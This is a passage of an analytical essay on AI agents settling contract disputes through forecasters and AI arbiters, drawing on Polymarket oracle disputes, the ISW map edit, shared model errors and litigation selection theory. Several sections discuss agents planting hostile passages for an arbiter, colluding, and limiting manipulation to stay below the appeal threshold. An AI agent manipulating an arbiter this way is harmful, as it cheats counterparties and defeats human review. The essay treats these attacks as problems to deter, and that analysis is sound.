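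In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would sign a deal by the end of the month giving the United States access to its rare-earth minerals. No deal had been signed, but the vote to settle the bet came out "yes". According to CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), one account that voted "yes" had about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest holdings used for voting. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the system had worked as intended.

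If it was an attack, it was not obviously profitable. CoinDesk put the cost of the tokens at more than 2 million dollars, while the contract's biggest winner made just over 55,000. But the holder kept the tokens and could use them in other votes, so the real cost of such an attack is any fall in the token's price. A fall of less than 3 percent would have wiped out the biggest winner's profit. A voting system of this kind is therefore safer if a wrong result visibly hurts the people who control it.

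The voting rules offer some protection. DL News explains that votes stay secret until polling ends and that voters in the minority pay a penalty. Secrecy stops people from copying votes already cast. But the penalty, like the one for Kleros jurors, discourages small holders from voting against the result they expect, so accounts with much less than half the tokens could decide the vote.

This matters because a few accounts hold much of the voting power. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. It linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. A platform for agent disputes should bar anyone with a stake in the result from voting, but that is hard to enforce unless an identifiable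 company has to vouch for each account.

Vague terms make these votes more valuable because they leave voters more to decide. In June 2026, traders disputed whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A contract for "high-quality labels" would give voters the same freedom, but stating an error rate would leave them much less to decide.

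Someone can also corrupt the source that a contract relies on. Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to settle bets on territory in Ukraine. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that on 15 November 2025 the map showed a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. A bet on the city's capture paid out, and then the advance disappeared from the map. Almost 100 million dollars was at stake in Polymarket's bets on the war that month (Meduza, 2025).

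The institute confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), but did not mention gambling or name a motive. According to Responsible Statecraft, a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit. The institute now marks on the map when each day's changes are final, so anyone who relies on the map can wait for the final version, but an insider could still alter it.

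The equivalent in the dataset dispute would be a contract that judges quality by a score on the seller's own website. It would be safer to require two independent sources to agree, and to send the case to the arbiter if they don't. This would also catch honest mistakes. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end. The bet was settled using a government website that staff updated a day late, so traders who had picked the right day lost.

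### Collusion and shared mistakes

Two companies claiming the same 10,000 dollars have little reason to collude unless someone else is paying. If an insurer covers the seller's losses, the seller could agree with a friendly buyer to submit a weak defence and split the payout. An insurer that accepts predicted rulings should therefore be able to see the evidence and object, just as the two companies can. The agents' developer could also have a stake in the outcome, for example if it supplies both agents and earns more from sellers than from buyers.

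Models can make the same mistakes without anyone colluding. In Arbel and Hoffman's test of 119 contracts, each of six models worked out the hidden clause about 87 percent of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, all six would have failed on the same contract about once in 250,000 contracts. All six failed on five of the 119, and on two of those they chose the same wrong answer.

All five hidden clauses reversed the usual legal or commercial rule. Across the whole set, the models were correct about 94 percent of the time when the clause was conventional and 60 percent when it was not. These figures are approximate because Arbel and Hoffman used a model to sort the clauses. The pattern is plausible, though, because models are trained on many ordinary contracts and their answers tend to follow the usual rule even when a contract departs from it.

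If both agents and the arbiter run on the same model, a company whose position matches standard practice could exploit this. Suppose a buyer paid extra for an unusual promise that every label in a dataset would be correct, but the promise was incompletely worded. The seller's agent might argue that datasets always contain some errors, and all three may find that persuasive. The forecast would then match the ruling and nobody would object, even though the buyer had not received what it paid for.

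Checking forecasts against rulings can't reveal a mistake that the forecaster and the arbiter share. Using an arbiter from a different developer should help somewhat, and disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely. Arbel and Hoffman suggest treating a panel as a way to replicate and contest an answer, rather than as independent verification. It would be better to have people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the models' answers. In another part of the same study, 84 model runs interpreted a clause in a supply contract correctly, but all of them got a follow-up question about it wrong. Human readers did much better on the follow-up.

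### Penalties and human appeal

If an arbiter simply ignores a planted passage, the failed attempt costs the agent nothing and it may as well try again. Penalties could make cheating unprofitable. Arbel and Hoffman compare manipulating a model's output to bribing an expert witness and want courts to punish it. If manipulation gains 1,250 dollars when it succeeds and nothing when the arbiter detects it, the penalty must be at least

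1,250 × (1 − d)/d,

where d is the chance of detection. That is 5,000 dollars if the arbiter catches one attempt in five, and 23,750 if it catches one in twenty.

Large penalties are dangerous when detection is unreliable. If the screening program wrongly flags 2 percent of honest submissions, a 5,000-dollar penalty costs an honest company an average of 100 dollars per dispute. A large penalty also gives the buyer a reason to plant hostile text in the seller's file and report it. The arbiter should impose a penalty only if it can establish who wrote the text, and the daily fingerprints would help it do so. Penalties also do little to deter an agent from testing 100 truthful drafts and sending the best one.

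Appeals to a human limit the damage from all of these attacks but don't prevent them. The buyer won't spend 800 dollars on a hearing to contest a forecast that is 700 dollars too low. An agent that could gain 1,250 dollars by manipulation may therefore limit its gain to just under 800 dollars to avoid an appeal. Refunding the cost of successful appeals would make small manipulations riskier.

The human also has to see the original evidence. If she reads only an AI's summary, a passage that misled the model may mislead her too. And someone has to suspect a problem, which is unlikely if the buyer's agent runs on the model that the seller has learned to fool.

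### When is a bias harmless?

A biased arbiter's rulings can still be useful. Hall argues that a model with known habits is acceptable in a prediction market because traders can allow for them, and he recommends fixing the exact model and instructions before anyone trades. The parties to a contract can likewise adjust the price for a known bias. If an arbiter is known to award every buyer 600 dollars too little, and one sale in 100 leads to a dispute, buyers should pay about 6 dollars less per dataset, which leaves neither side better or worse off on average.

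This depends on both sides knowing about the bias when they agree on the price, and on the bias affecting similar companies equally, whatever they spend on lawyers or computing. Even then, the bias can lead to worse data. A seller that pays 600 dollars less for each dispute over bad labels has less incentive to check them, and a lower price doesn't restore that incentive. If the bias is so strong that a buyer's chance of winning falls below 8 percent, the buyer can no longer credibly threaten a hearing.

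Manipulation is much harder to price because buyers don't know which sellers are doing it. Suppose half the sellers have found a way to cut the buyer's expected award from 6,000 dollars to 1,000. With one dispute per 100 sales, this saves each of them 50 dollars per sale. Buyers who can't tell the sellers apart will pay every seller 25 dollars less. The manipulators still gain 25 dollars per sale, while the honest sellers lose 25. Some honest sellers will start cheating and others will leave, so buyers will lower their offers again.

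The traders in the minerals market had a similar problem. They could read the contract and Polymarket's clarification of it, but the result went against both the clarification and users' expectations, as a spokesperson admitted. CoinDesk reports that Polymarket refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". A trader who expects more votes like that has to guess how the largest token holders will vote, so the price becomes a poor guide to whether anyone will sign a deal.

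## What happens to the arbiter when almost every dispute settles?

A forecaster learns to predict a human arbiter's rulings from past ones, and every settlement means one fewer to learn from. If prediction worked so well that only one dispute in twenty reached the arbiter, the forecaster would have to predict the rulings in the other nineteen from a small and unusual sample. Agents can run an AI arbiter as often as they like, so they won't run short of rulings, but the arbiter's standards can still go out of date.

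### Why close disputes reach the arbiter

Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that go to court are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the Priest-Klein model step by step in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, and it fits the dataset dispute well.

Suppose the arbiter orders a full refund whenever more than 5 percent of the labels are wrong. Both agents know this rule, but each has to estimate the error rate and is typically off by one percentage point. If the buyer estimates 5 percent, it puts its chance of winning at 50 percent. If the seller estimates 4 percent, it puts the buyer's chance at 16 percent. Those forecasts are 34 points apart. With hearing costs of 2,000 dollars, the agents can settle only if the gap is 20 points or less.

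Suppose the labels are much worse, and the estimates are 8 and 7 percent. The agents still disagree by one point about the labels, but the buyer puts its chance of winning at 99.9 percent and the seller puts the buyer's chance at 97.7 percent. They settle for roughly the full refund. When the labels are clearly good, the two forecasts are similarly close, and the buyer gets little or nothing.

Disagreement about the facts therefore leads to a hearing mainly when the dispute is near the line. With these costs, 32 percent of disputes exactly on the line would go to the arbiter, compared with about 9 percent two points away and 1 percent three points away.

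As both sides' estimates improve, the disputes that reach the arbiter are closer to the line between winning and losing. About as many fall just above the line as just below it, whatever the overall mix of disputes, so claimants win about half the rulings. Priest and Klein predicted this only for sides with equal stakes. If losing would also damage the seller's reputation, the seller will settle more of the disputes it might lose, and claimants will win less than half of the disputes that still reach the arbiter.

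### What a forecaster learns from close disputes

Suppose 1,000 buyers complain in a year, and the arbiter would find for 700 of them. All the disputes settle except 50 close ones, and buyers win 25 of those. A forecaster that takes its base rate from the rulings will put a typical buyer's chance of winning at 50 percent instead of 70, which costs the buyer 2,000 dollars on a 10,000-dollar claim.

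A forecaster that reads the files may do much better. If sellers win when 4.8 percent of the labels are wrong and lose when 5.2 percent are, it can easily forecast that a seller would lose a dispute over a dataset with 12 percent wrong. But it can go wrong if it sees only some of the relevant facts. Suppose a written warranty helps buyers. Most buyers with a warranty settle, and the few who reach the arbiter have a weakness elsewhere in their case. They win about half the time, like the buyers without a warranty who reach the arbiter, so a forecaster that can't see the weakness will estimate that warranties make no difference.

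*Conflict Analytics*, an article on using data science to resolve disputes, recommends training on negotiated outcomes as well as rulings, because most disputes end in negotiation. That is good advice when people use their own judgment to settle, but if agents settle at the forecast, the settlements only repeat the forecaster's predictions.

Making the forecast a default changes which disputes reach the arbiter. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 buyers a 60 percent chance of winning, and that estimate is right for 950 of them. The other 50 have evidence that the forecaster lacks, which raises their chance to 90 percent. If only those 50 object, buyers will win about 45 of the rulings. A forecaster that treated these rulings as typical would raise its forecast to 90 percent for everyone.

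### How well the selection theory has held up

The general claim that disputes with a ruling differ from those without one has held up well. Klerman and Lee's best evidence is a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review medical malpractice files. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for claims that didn't.

Thirteenth-century judges provided another test when they stopped honoring settlements in private prosecutions and had juries decide those cases anyway. Klerman and Lee report that juries convicted 82 percent of defendants in litigated cases and 37 percent in settled ones. They later describe the plaintiffs' win rate at trial as low, so they may have swapped the figures, but the two groups differed greatly either way. A study of New York injury cases, by contrast, found almost no selection. The average settlement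 nearly matched the average trial award, counting cases the plaintiff lost as zero.

The 50 percent prediction has done worse, since nearly all studies of trial win rates find some other figure. Waldfogel found win rates close to 50 percent where about a tenth of cases went to trial, and rates far from 50 percent where many more did. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) fitted the model to trial rates and win rates together. The model matched the data for four of six case types.

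Private information is one reason for the failures. In the earlier example of the secret audit, only sellers with good audits go to a hearing, so buyers win 40 percent of the rulings instead of the 60 percent they would win if the arbiter heard every dispute. Another reason is that courts are further from the theory's limiting case than Priest and Klein thought. They inferred a settlement rate of 99 percent from a trial rate of 1 percent, but judges also end many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds and note that it is often 20 percent or lower in other countries.

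Priest and Klein seem to have been wrong to think selection was so strong that win rates could reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims. Siegelman and Donohue expected recessions to bring weaker employment discrimination claims, because people who can't find new work have more reason to sue, and they found that plaintiffs' win rate did fall. A forecaster can therefore learn something from a change in win rates, but it can't correct its base rate with a standard formula, because the size and direction of the error depend on why the other disputes settled.

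### Who pays for a precedent?

A ruling also helps people who had no part in the dispute. Suppose a ruling on what "high-quality labels" means would save 500 other pairs of companies 20 dollars each in arguments and bad forecasts, or 10,000 dollars in total. The two companies in the dispute would receive none of that, and they save 2,000 dollars by settling, so they settle. Every other pair in their position does the same. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can easily charge the people who enjoy it.

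Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat past rulings as a stock of capital that loses value as conditions change, so courts have to keep adding to it. They counted citations in 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975. Half the citations to courts other than the Supreme Court were to decisions less than 4.3 years old. The average age was about 16 years in contract and injury cases and 4 years in civil rights cases. Age is only a rough measure of lost value, since courts may cite recent decisions more often just because there are more of them.

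If precedents in a new trade lost half their value every 4.3 years, the total value of the stock of precedents would fall by about 15 percent a year without new rulings. If an arbiter went from 100 useful rulings a year to 5, the stock would still have just over half its earlier value after 4.3 years. Forecasts would remain fairly good for a while, so a platform could easily believe that settling nearly everything had done no harm.

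Landes and Posner also describe a "superprecedent", a ruling so clear that it prevents disputes altogether. A shortage of new rulings may therefore sometimes mean that the old ones are preventing disputes. They thought superprecedents were rare, because a specific ruling covers few disputes and a general one leaves room for argument.

### When the arbiter follows the forecast

*Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (Casey and Niblett, 2020) examines what would happen if courts used algorithms to replicate past cases. Their later article, *Problems with Probability* (2025), gives the example of a cyclist who sues a delivery company for a million dollars. The case depends on whether the driver was an employee, and an algorithm gives the cyclist an 80 percent chance of winning, meaning courts would find for her in 80 of 100 such cases. Courts may decide the other 20 differently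 because judges differ or because the algorithm leaves out some facts.

If courts turned such forecasts into all-or-nothing rulings, all 100 cyclists would win, and settlements would rise to match. A forecaster trained on the new rulings would then predict a certain win, and nothing in its training data would show that judges used to disagree.

Casey and Niblett consider letting the algorithm decide only easy cases, those with forecasts below 5 percent or above 95. This would have little effect on settlements, though they warn that courts trying to save money would be tempted to widen those ranges. It would also do little for the dataset arbiter, because agents settle most easy disputes anyway. Most disputes that still reach her are close, and always following the forecast would change the most outcomes in close disputes.

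An arbiter can make a forecast self-fulfilling without adopting it outright. Suppose she would rule for 60 percent of a group of buyers without seeing a forecast, but the forecaster predicts 70 percent. If she gives the forecast nine-tenths of the weight, she will rule for 69 percent. The forecast will then appear to be only one point too high, an error that would take thousands of rulings to detect. If standards changed so that she would rule for only 30 percent on her own, but the forecast stayed at 70 percent, she would still rule for 66 percent.

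The obvious precaution is to keep the forecast out of the arbiter's file. This is easy with an AI arbiter. A human arbiter might still see a public market price, so the market should hide its prices from her until she has ruled.

### New kinds of dispute

Hiding the forecast from the arbiter doesn't help with disputes she never hears. Suppose sellers start using AI to label their data, and errors that used to be scattered now fall almost entirely in one rare category. The overall error rate is 3 percent, but the dataset is useless to a buyer who needs that category. Sellers with error rates below 5 percent have tended to win in past rulings, so the forecaster gives the buyer a 5 percent chance of winning. A hearing isn't worth its cost at those odds, so the buyer settles for 500 dollars. The next buyer gets the same forecast, because there has been no new ruling. A buyer who thought the old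 rulings didn't apply would object, but its agent may be relying on the same rulings as the forecaster.

Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, calls this danger "super stare decisis", after the Latin name for following precedent. Her example is Elisa B. v. Superior Court (California, 2005), in which a woman sought child support from her former partner, another woman, for twins conceived during their relationship. The statute used the words "mother" and "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The state's supreme court drew on rulings about other unusual families, including a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and ordered the former partner to pay.

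Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have given this claim much chance, partly because the machine learning of the time was poor at analogy. Current models are much better at it, so that part of her argument has weakened. But a good forecaster might still have put the chance at 20 percent, and a lawyer paid only for wins might have turned the client away. In 2014 and 2015, before such tools were common, Alexander and her colleagues had already seen employment lawyers move from discrimination claims to wage claims that were easier to prove. She also sees a reason for hope, because better forecasts could let lawyers fill their caseloads with safe claims and so take on a few risky ones. She leaves open which effect will be larger.

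When rulings stop, the loss depends on whether they were improving the rules. The economists Gennaioli and Shleifer model judges who overrule old precedents or distinguish new cases from them. In their model, rules become fully efficient only in very special circumstances, but they improve on average under more plausible conditions. An arbiter who never hears a new kind of dispute can't make those improvements.

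### Why study a case that could go either way?

In *The Judging Game*, Katz and Sandroni (2022) ask how the selection of cases that reach a judge affects her incentives. In their model, cases are either easy, with clearly stronger arguments on one side, or hard, with evenly balanced arguments. If judges study every case, both sides can predict the result of an easy one, so they settle it, and only hard cases reach the judge. Studying a hard case doesn't change the judge's beliefs, so an unbiased judge might as well toss a coin, and a biased one rules according to her bias.

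A judge who notices this will think careful study is wasted effort. But if judges stop studying cases, and everyone knows it, easy cases become unpredictable and start coming to court. Judges then make mistakes they could have avoided, so studying becomes worthwhile again. Katz and Sandroni conclude that judges will study some cases and not others. Reducing the effort it takes to study a case doesn't make judges study more of them, because the two sides respond by settling more of the easy ones. The model describes what rational judges would do, and Katz and Sandroni don't claim real judges behave this way.

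An AI arbiter avoids the problem if its operator commits it to reading every file in full. For a human arbiter, random referral would help by sending her some easy cases. Suppose studying a file costs her 100 dollars' worth of time, a mistake in an easy case costs her 2,000 dollars in lost reputation, and she would get half of the easy cases wrong without studying. Studying every file is then worthwhile if at least a tenth of her cases are easy and she can't tell in advance which ones. If 50 hard disputes reach her each year, random referral needs to add only about six easy ones a year.

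### Who loses

People with new kinds of claim lose out most directly, because they need a ruling and the forecast discourages them from seeking one. Anyone who has a single dispute with a company that has thousands is also at a disadvantage. The company can consider future rulings as well as the present dispute, and it knows how its earlier disputes ended.

American insurers already use this advantage. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes Colossus, a program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used to value injury claims. An adjuster enters details of the accident, the treatment and even the claimant's lawyer, and the program recommends a settlement range. Insurers reportedly settle car accident claims for about 20 percent less than before they adopted it. The claims data are confidential, so an injured driver's lawyer can't easily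 build an equivalent.

Walmart worked with a law firm and a technology company to develop different tools that reportedly predict how a workplace or slip-and-fall claim would end and what fighting it would cost. A company with such tools can settle the strong claims and take the weak ones to a ruling, which Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers". This affects later forecasts in the same way as a marketplace choosing its hearings to mislead a forecaster, but the company may only be trying to save money.

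Win rates can't show how far this has gone. If companies settle more of the strong claims, plaintiffs' win rate will fall even though the plaintiffs who settled got paid. The harm comes later, when rulings on the remaining weak claims reduce what the next plaintiff can expect. Plaintiffs won 70 percent of federal civil cases that ended in a judgment in 1985, and around 40 percent or less in recent decades. Engstrom treats the fall as a sign that the system has tilted towards powerful litigants, but companies settling more of the strong claims could also explain it.

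In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) expect software to narrow the gap between the two sides' litigation costs but widen the gap in what they know. They doubt that outcome prediction will work well, partly because confidential settlements leave few examples to learn from. That shortage makes a large company's private records even more valuable.

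Giving both sides the same forecast reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Like the seller with a private audit, the marketplace can object when its records show that the forecast is too high and stay silent when it is too low. With the odds and hearing costs from that example, buyers would average $4,600 instead of $6,000.

The imbalance could be worst in forced arbitration, where a company's standard contract makes customers or workers give up the right to sue. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites a finding that 81 of the 100 largest American companies had such clauses in consumer contracts. He expects AI to decide cases there before it does so in court, because companies want cheaper hearings and arbitration is already private, often with no written reasons. The company also typically pays the arbitrator's fees, which gives the arbitrator a reason to please it. Horton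 argues that the federal law making courts enforce arbitration clauses covers only decisions by a "person", so each state could decide whether to allow AI arbitrators.

### Keeping the rulings coming

Random referral corrects the base rate because it selects clear disputes as well as close ones. Hearing 100 of the 1,000 disputes would typically put the estimate within about 5 points of the true 70 percent. It would cost 200,000 dollars, which the platform could raise by charging 200 dollars per dispute. That fee is acceptable for a claim of 10,000 dollars but far too high for a claim of 40 dollars. Random referral is also a poor way to find new kinds of dispute. If two disputes in 1,000 involve the rare-category problem, referring one dispute in ten would select one of them about once in five years.

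Test cases are better for that. When the forecaster has seen few similar disputes, the platform could pay for a hearing, since everyone on it would benefit from the ruling. The platform should choose the case, because a marketplace would offer the one it was most likely to win. If the two companies still prefer to settle, the arbiter could rule afterwards for the record only, much as the thirteenth-century judges took verdicts in settled cases. The companies' agents would then have little reason to argue hard, so the platform would have to pay someone to argue each side.

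Alexander suggests training prediction tools on extra examples of new claims that succeeded. That might persuade more lawyers to take such claims, but it is a bad idea for a forecast that sets a payment, because sellers would pay too much whenever a claim looked new.

Published reasons make each ruling more useful. As Landes and Posner point out, a single decision establishes only the narrow rule needed to explain its result, and a broader rule usually takes a series of decisions. If an arbiter explained that she cared about errors in the category the buyer needed, her explanation would help settle many disputes that a bare "refund granted" would not. Publication would also give one-off buyers some of the information a marketplace already has in its records. Publishing reasons would take the arbiter's time and reduce the companies' privacy, although a summary without names would protect most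 of what they want to hide.

An AI arbiter needs a different remedy. Agents can ask it about invented disputes for a few cents each, so they don't need test cases or a lottery to find out how it would rule. But if the contract fixes the model version and instructions, as it should to keep rulings predictable, the arbiter will apply the same standard in five years even if the trade has changed. People therefore have to review the standard, perhaps once a year, using recent complaints that the arbiter handled badly under the old instructions.

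Large marketplaces will send lawyers to every review and occasional buyers will not, so the platform should pay someone to represent the buyers. Each change to the arbiter's instructions will make forecasts less certain until agents have rerun old disputes under the new ones. A new standard should apply only to contracts signed after its publication. Otherwise, agents that expect to do worse under it will rush to file every doubtful claim before it takes effect.
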